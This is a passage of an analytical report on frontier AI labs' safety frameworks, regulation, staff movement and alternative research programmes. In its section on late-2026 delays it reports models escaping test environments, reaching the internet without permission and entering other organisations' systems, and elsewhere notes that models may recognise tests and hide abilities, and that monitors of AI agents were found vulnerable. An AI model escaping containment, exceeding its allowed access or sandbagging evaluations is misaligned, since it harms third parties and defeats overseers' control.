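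- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence**, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for four layers of control. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, these are controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

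The dates show which requirements could have influenced which frameworks.

| Date | What the labs did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes version 1.0 | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its trial version | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes version 1.0 (17 May) | Seoul commitments (21 May) |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 2.0, Meta's first framework, xAI's draft | Paris summit deadline |
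| April 2025 | OpenAI's version 2 drops persuasion | |
| July 2025 | | EU code names harmful manipulation |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 3.0 widens its list of dangers (22 September) | California's SB 53 becomes law (29 September) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0 | |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate legal framework | |
| September 2026 | | White House Accord |

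The labs invented the format, since all three early frameworks came before the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind's appeared four days before the summit where Google signed them, and the timing was probably deliberate. The commitments had a clearer effect on companies that had no framework yet, as Meta and xAI both produced their first within days of the Paris deadline. California could then require companies to publish and follow frameworks partly because several had shown it was possible.

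The treatment of manipulation gives the best evidence that the law changed the content. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped manipulation from the dangers its framework tracks and said it would handle the issue through its terms of service instead. Three months later the EU code put harmful manipulation on its own list. That September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was expanding its risk domains, mainly by adding manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI covered manipulation again, along with loss of control, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said this document explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Google DeepMind may have been planning its change anyway, but OpenAI openly gives a legal reason for its own.

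Governments can also make labs behave alike without changing their safety frameworks. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, after making a similar request to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House Accord came too late to have influenced any current framework, but it may affect the next ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models.

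### The current versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has changed least recently.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research together with misalignment |
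| Top threshold for AI research | Progress at twice the 2018–2024 rate | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a superhuman AI researcher | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or fully automated research |
| Outside review | Reviewers examine risk reports, and the company's outside trustees can request a review | Third-party tests and expert opinions where the company finds them useful | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
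| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with oversight by the board and trustees | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group and oversight by a board committee | Google's own governance bodies |
| If rivals are less careful | Promises to delay a dangerous model depend on having a lead | May lower its requirements, with public notice | Version 2.0 said that adoption could depend on what others do |

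All three lists include weapons and automated AI research, but the thresholds differ more than the lists do. An AI that tripled the pace of research would cross Anthropic's threshold but could fall short of OpenAI's top one. It would probably meet OpenAI's lower threshold, which is an AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, but that threshold requires weaker safeguards. Two labs could therefore get the same result from the same test on the same model and be committed to different safeguards.

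Of the labs' written policies, Anthropic's gives outsiders the largest role. According to its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the stricter security in that version of Google DeepMind's framework but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on the company's own judgement.

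### When a competitor doesn't follow the rules

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all written exceptions into their safety frameworks, because a lab that follows strict rules may fall behind one that doesn't. In 2023 Anthropic's exception applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had comparable clauses by April 2025.

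OpenAI's clause attracted the most attention. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously promised to release nothing above "medium". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the danger in the world had changed and that its own adjustment wouldn't add much to it. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

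The reasoning is that if one company has already released a dangerous tool to everyone, a second company protects few people by withholding another. This argument works for a single lab but can fail when several labs act on it. Suppose the first reckless release creates a 4% chance of catastrophe, and each later one adds one percentage point. Four later labs could each truthfully call their own contribution small, but together they would double the risk to 8%. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem only if someone adds up the contributions, and no lab is responsible for doing that.

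Anthropic went further in February 2026. Apart from that exception, its earlier policy had tied deployment to specific safeguards, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that no single company could meet some of the highest requirements. The company still promises to delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead, but not if rivals are close behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping promises the company wouldn't fulfil. It also raises the concern that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

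Competition is a more likely cause of the timing of Anthropic's rewrite than California's law. The rewrite came less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and a company that must follow its published framework has a reason to promise less. But Anthropic had already published a separate compliance document for California in December 2025, so it didn't need to change its main policy for that reason. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

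A unified project would have no domestic competitor to cite as a reason for relaxing its rules. It could still cite a foreign one, but an international project that included China would mostly lose that excuse too.

### Whether the same words mean the same practice

Under Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, organisations adopt a policy and carry on as before, so frameworks would be poor evidence of what labs do. The broadest check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent reviewers grade nine companies. The grades below are from July.

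| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies with higher grades for their safety frameworks also tend to get higher grades for risk assessment. The correlation is about 0.95 when letter grades are converted to grade points in the usual way, but it comes mostly from the gap between the leading companies and the rest. The top three have different grades for their frameworks but the same grade for risk assessment, where the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. The reviewers also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a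 company that writes well about its tests may get higher grades for both. Mistral comes last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest rules.

There is better evidence that Anthropic's policy affects its work, because the company has let people look for failures and has admitted some. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out standard ways of getting a model's best performance. In one area, it also hadn't designed its tests to provide the margin of safety the policy required. It then changed the rules, partly by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. In 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company that kept its framework purely for show would have little reason to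 invite this. But GovAI points out that the public still relies largely on Anthropic's own reports.

OpenAI's framework has also had visible effects. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework still doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it commits the company to rather little once a model has crossed a threshold.

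Labs with similar rules can act very differently, as the delays in late 2026 show. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). By the end of that month, Mascellino reports, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Only on 30 November did Anthropic announce that it would put off pretraining its next model until at least January, and Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

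The incidents may have differed in seriousness, so the comparison is imperfect. But the frameworks don't seem to have determined the outcome in either case. OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model is able to do, but its September delay followed something a model did. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even if its policy didn't require it. Executives apparently made the decision at both companies, and comparing documents can't measure their judgement.

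### One format, one set of gaps

A common format lets outsiders compare labs and hold them to their commitments. The index could grade nine companies on their frameworks because the documents address the same questions. If one lab sets its top threshold for AI research at a doubling of progress and another sets it at a fivefold increase, a regulator can ask the second lab why its threshold is higher. SB 53 also makes companies' promises legally binding, which would be difficult if each company described its precautions in its own terms.

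Similar frameworks may lead the labs to overlook the same danger. So far, their lists of dangers have differed enough to give some protection. Anthropic's 2025 policy kept cyberattacks under observation without setting a formal threshold, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list in the same year that OpenAI removed it. If a single project had replaced the labs and adopted OpenAI's list in April 2025, no competitor would have had a longer list to show what was missing.

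The frameworks differ much less in their method, since they all depend on tests of what a model can do. A model that recognises a test may hide its abilities or behave unusually well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic had already said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If the tests stop working, every lab's thresholds stop working at the same time, whatever numbers they use.

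The labs also mostly judge one model at a time. Suppose making a weapon takes four difficult steps, and each of four labs' models can help with a different one. Every model might pass its own lab's test, but someone who used all four would have help with every step.

Laws that adopt the labs' format can make such gaps harder to close. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand AI-assisted frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition. The EU code covers more risks, because companies that sign its safety chapter must look for large-scale risks beyond the four it names.

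## How staff, training and departures shape the labs

The people who write safety frameworks and train models have often done the same job for a competitor. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the frontier labs as one tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool of researchers. DiMaggio and Powell would expect this shared hiring to make the labs more alike. But people also leave because they disagree with their lab, and some of them start a new one.

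### Who moves where

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three rivals. Older figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million professionals, and from Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an automated tally of job moves reported in the news.

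| Route | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind to Anthropic | 25% of leavers | Zeki, year to August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind to Meta | 21% of leavers | Zeki |
| Google DeepMind to OpenAI | 14% of leavers | Zeki |
| OpenAI to Anthropic | 8 moves for each one back | SignalFire, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Almost 11 moves for each one back | SignalFire |
| OpenAI to Meta | 14 reported moves | Keenable, January 2025 to August 2026 |
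| Google DeepMind to Meta | 10 reported moves | Keenable |

The Keenable counts are rough. They cover only moves reported in the press, so they over-represent famous researchers, and the same tool found 50 moves between labs in its first run but 41 in another.

SignalFire also measured retention, the share of people hired in the previous two years who were still there. Fortune (2025) reports 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. Zeki compares hires with departures. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

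These ratios partly measure growth. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, one that grows by 20% hires three people for each leaver, while one that doubles in size hires eleven. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and Google DeepMind's by 27%, so the gap between their ratios exaggerates the difference in how willing people are to stay.

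Meta's 2025 hiring campaign, for a "superintelligence" unit under Alexandr Wang, was the largest single burst of staff movement. In Keenable's larger tally, more than half of all the moves took place in June and July of that year. Meta hired all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. Several of the expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. LeCun, who championed V-JEPA, left Meta a few months after the burst. The timing is consistent with Meta becoming more like its rivals, but it doesn't show that the new staff caused the change.

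*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, the years before ChatGPT. The 10% of firms that hired the most took 56% of AI recruits in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But each year about 27% of the best-connected American employers of AI staff dropped out of that group, compared with about 10% for other kinds of work. The study identifies AI jobs by keywords, and its leading employers include JPMorgan Chase and Walmart, so it describes the wider market better than it describes frontier labs.

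### What people take with them

Researchers have tacit knowledge, which they gain from practice and seldom write down. A technical report may give the settings for a successful training run, but someone who worked on the run also knows which warning signs turned out to be harmless. Such people matter more when labs publish less. For example, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers in 2025, but its researchers can still change employers during it.

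*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces several methods through the careers of the people behind them. Jared Kaplan worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. He later co-founded Anthropic, where the same laws guided the company's strategy. John Schulman, who did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

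Research strategies also move between labs. At OpenAI, Jan Leike proposed building an AI just good enough to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up everything else. He now helps lead alignment science at Anthropic. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the AI safety field devotes most of its money and people to this strategy.

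Labs can also converge without exchanging staff. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot don't compete for the same people as the American labs. Yet both followed OpenAI into reasoning models within months, so published papers and visible results were evidently enough to produce this degree of similarity. Staff moves probably matter more for what the labs keep secret, which is also what outsiders are least able to check.

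### Shared teachers

Researchers at rival labs may have learned from the same people. MATS places newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks, and those mentors come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as independent groups. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Apollo now helps assess OpenAI's models.

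MATS says it has trained more than 500 researchers. Of those who finished before 2025, it says 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. MATS had earlier announced that more than 200 alumni were at the three American labs, the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo and similar organisations, but it did not give a figure for each. In a voluntary MATS survey, 123 alumni said how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21).

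MATS's selection process could make its participants more alike. For summer 2026, language models screened and scored about 2,200 applications, and roughly 600 candidates in the largest track went on to apply to particular mentors. In earlier rounds, each mentor's group reviewed its own applicants. If the shared scoring system undervalues a candidate's unusual background, every mentor now loses that candidate, whereas under the old system one of them might have accepted the person.

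Kidd compares MATS to an index fund with a stake in many theories. This gives some protection against a monoculture, because a fellow can choose a mentor with an unpopular idea. But an index fund also invests most in the largest companies. Likewise, if most available mentors work on the dominant strategy, most fellows will learn it, even though nobody at MATS has favoured it.

### Why Californian labs can't stop people leaving

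California does not enforce non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. The rule dates from 1872 and covers most staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who work in the state. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where courts have traditionally enforced such agreements if their terms are reasonable.

In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helps to explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced them, so an engineer who changed employers there might have to wait a year or two, by which time much of their knowledge was out of date. Californian companies would each have preferred to keep their knowledge to themselves, but Gilson thought they all gained from the exchange they couldn't prevent. He compared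 the two states' laws and business histories but did not measure how much knowledge moved.

The same year, Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut checked where the patents that cited important semiconductor patents came from. In some regions, especially Silicon Valley, the citing patents were local more often than comparable patents were. They then followed the patent holders' careers and found that knowledge spread more within a region when engineers moved between its firms.

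Neither study shows that mobility makes companies' methods more alike. A firm can cite a competitor's patent and still build a different chip. California's rule also lets someone with an unpopular idea start a rival company immediately, which a non-compete would forbid.

Labs have other ways to keep staff. Employees can lose valuable shares if they leave early, and they are not allowed to take trade secrets with them. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios. Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly extracting confidential information from people it was recruiting.

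### Whether spin-outs try something new

Most of the prominent AI start-ups of the past few years began with people who had left a larger lab. The table draws on Fletcher and Khan and on Nolan.

| Company | Started | Where the founders came from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others |
| Mistral | 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI (Ilya Sutskever) |
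| Reflection AI | 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | Google DeepMind (David Silver) |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google (Jeff Dean and three colleagues) |

A new company adds variety only if it does something its founders' old employers would not have done. Three of these companies have released enough work to compare with their stated aims.

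Anthropic's founders wanted a lab that put safety first. Its main product, Claude, is a chatbot and coding agent that competes directly with OpenAI's, and Fletcher and Khan argue that its success accelerated the race its founders had partly hoped to moderate. Its safety research is more distinctive, especially in interpretability, where it does a large share of the labs' work. Chris Olah had worked on interpretability at OpenAI before leaving, so Anthropic mostly expanded an existing programme, though OpenAI might never have assigned so many people to it.

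Mistral set out to be more open and more economical than the American labs, and it has released the weights of many models. Fletcher and Khan could not decide whether this was a different route to general intelligence or the usual one on a smaller budget. Mistral's adoption of DeepSeek's sparse attention supports the second view. Its steep fall on the transparency index suggests that even its openness is now inconsistent.

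Thinking Machines Lab said at its launch that it wanted AI that people could understand and customise. Many of its founders had worked on post-training GPT-4o. It has since released Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune open models, and its own model, Inkling. Tinker serves the stated aim by giving outsiders control that the big labs usually keep, but it makes the standard method easier to use rather than replacing it.

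All three companies kept the main method and changed what surrounds it, because investors were paying for their founders' skill at making large language models work. Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge because it aims to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. Founders who leave the labs do sometimes make a larger break, as Silver and LeCun did by starting companies built on other methods.

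A spin-out can also lose its founders to big labs. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first funding round, but three of its founders returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. Lilian Weng left in July, the fourth co-founder to go within a year, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI too. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta. People who make these moves take whatever they learned from trying something different to the big labs, which broadens those labs' range of ideas but tends to reduce the number of independent teams.

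### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that the labs' safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it, and that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). His complaint was about what the race would lead to, so it is little evidence of Anthropic's conduct up to then.

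David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture broken and said its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures.

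Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. The company's growth explains most of this, so it is weak evidence of mass departures. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has roughly doubled every year. At that rate, anyone who had worked there for three and a half years would be in the longest-serving tenth even if nobody had ever left.

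On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He concedes that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work still isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he invites readers to join efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI by other means.

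If people take this advice, the labs could lose the staff most likely to object. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers doubt its main approach. If half of them leave and the lab replaces them with believers, the chance that a random five-person review panel contains no doubter rises from 16% to 44%. If one doubter is enough to raise a problem, the lab has lost a good deal of protection, even though the number of doubters in the world is the same.

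Plenty of disagreement remains inside the labs so far. Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a July letter, more than 1,300 lab employees asked for ways to slow development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). New hires can also replace some of those who leave. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design Claude's character and constitution.

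But disagreement among a lab's staff doesn't add much variety to its research if they all still train the same kind of model. Coxon said in an interview republished by The Bhutanese that many colleagues shared his fears and had become resigned to the race, so they concentrated on making their own part as safe as they could.

People who leave can speak more freely, but most can't expect to reach as many people as Coxon, whose post had more than 115 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings since 2023 that came from more senior people and had much less effect.

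Researchers who leave a lab can also do work that the lab wouldn't pay for, or that is more useful when done from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). An evaluator at METR can examine several companies' models and doesn't depend on any one of them for promotion. But METR sees only what each company agrees to show it.

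Some dissenters keep working at the frontier by moving to a competitor. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that safety had fallen behind its products, and continued the same kind of research at Anthropic with a frontier lab's models and computing power. Fletcher and Khan see a drawback in this pattern, since safety researchers gather at Anthropic and may have little influence on OpenAI's models. But under a unified project, someone in Leike's position would have to win the argument internally or give up working at the frontier.

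## Approaches pursued outside the frontier labs

LeCun left Meta and Silver left Google DeepMind to work on methods they preferred to the standard one. If the labs' shared method had a basic flaw, a replacement might come from research programmes like these, which reject or replace a main part of that method. Merging the labs wouldn't directly close programmes that belong to other organisations.

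| Programme | What it replaces | Strongest result | Money and people, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (Yann LeCun) | Predicting words or pixels | A robot arm that plans its own movements | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Learning from human text | A Go program that taught itself | $1.1 billion; Silver and six senior recruits |
| Oak Lab (Richard Sutton) | Freezing a model after training | A network that kept learning over thousands of tasks | Sutton and co-founder Khurram Javed |
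| Program synthesis (Ndea and others) | Storing every skill in a network's weights | Reasoning puzzles solved without a neural network | Ndea's founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop |
| LawZero (Yoshua Bengio) | Rewarding a model for the effects of its answers | A mathematical safety argument | Up to C$300 million in new public money; at least ten researchers |

The first three results come from work the founders did before starting their organisations. Staff numbers are harder to find than funding figures, so the number of people listed is a minimum.

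Companies outside the frontier labs don't always use a different method. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, is a world model for 3D scenes, but it is a transformer that improves with more computing power.

### World models that don't draw pictures

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's argument that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun has often supported this with an estimate that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes over 16,000 waking hours. But Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is also about 10¹⁴ bytes at four bytes per token. Since the amounts of data are about the same, the argument has to rest on what text leaves out.

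AMI is developing the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the design behind Meta's V-JEPA 2. An encoder E turns an observation o into an embedding. A predictor P then estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action a. Slightly simplified, the training loss in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) is

‖P(E(o_k), a_k) − E(o_{k+1})‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the prediction error. Minimising it alone allows a useless solution in which E gives every observation the same embedding and P is always right. The second term prevents this by penalising embeddings that don't spread out. The model plans several steps ahead by applying P repeatedly, then comparing the results with the goal as V-JEPA 2 does.

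The robot version of V-JEPA 2, which plans without generating pixels, takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). Sixteen seconds is still slow for a robot. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a model that plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. It has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. *LeWAM* (2026) adds a way for the same model to propose actions, so that planning can start from sensible candidates.

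Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. Products are further off, and Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

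### Learning from experience

Ineffable Intelligence aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest seed round to date. Four of the six new "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind.

The frontier labs already use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so Silver's approach is distinctive because it does without human text. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards alone, started from a base model that had been trained on much of the internet. The best evidence for Silver's approach is AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. It was given only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaStar, the StarCraft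 II program that three of the recruits worked on with Silver, is weaker evidence because it began by imitating human games. Go also has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and someone would have to supply substitutes for both before the method could work in medicine or law.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to training a model and then freezing it. In July he left games programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab hopes eventually to build an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). A single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts. Sutton and Khurram Javed base their case for continuous learning on their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent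 or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

In 2024 Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained a network on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another. Its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a tiny share of the least useful neurons, which keeps the network learning. Sutton now says that the ideas behind it also make "catastrophic forgetting" totally curable. That is a separate problem, in which a network loses old knowledge even if it still learns new tasks well.

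### Searching for programs

Program synthesis searches for a short program that fits a set of examples, instead of adjusting a neural network's weights to fit them. A typical puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. A synthesiser tries combinations of operations such as "rotate" and "fill" until one reproduces all the examples.

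The main difficulty in program synthesis is the number of possible programs. With 100 operations, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, five-step programs. If a neural network could narrow each step to five likely operations, only 3,125 would remain. Ndea, which Chollet started with Knoop after leaving Google, uses deep learning to guide program synthesis in this way, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

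In the clearest recent test of the symbolic half, two independent researchers, Case and Danger, built AlexNot, which they describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot has no neural network and gives priority to programs that compress the data best. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles of this kind, at $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger report as better than either system alone. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic methods.

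AlexNot isn't competitive on score alone. Mowshowitz reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot's advantages are that it costs almost nothing to run and that a person can read every step of its reasoning.

Unorthodox research programmes also borrow from one another. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a robot system that is built on JEPA predictors and is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit symbols. A flaw in JEPA would affect that system as well as AMI's.

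### A predictor without goals

Bengio's alternative, called Scientist AI, starts from a worry about where AI systems get their goals. A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and training on people's approval then rewards answers for their effect on the reader. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a design with three stages:

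- The system rewrites its training data so that most text becomes a record that someone claimed something, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, proofs and completed computations count as facts.
- A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given this evidence. The consequences of its answers never affect its training.
- Ordinary, inspectable code decides what to release, and uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate the harm an answer could do.

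The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a threshold α compared with staying silent. If α is 1, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, because this adds 1.10 to the log-odds. It allows an answer that raises the risk from 20% to 30%, which adds only 0.54, although the absolute increase in risk is far larger. An α of 0.5 would block both, but also more harmless answers.

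Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not reward this. As with Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques, the result depends on whether the errors are independent. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by missing data.

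The design is far from a finished system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the first stage must do but don't yet have a complete algorithm for it. LawZero has published experiments testing whether other developers' open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, can detect changes to their own activations. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that even a working Predictor would need independent checks and operational controls.

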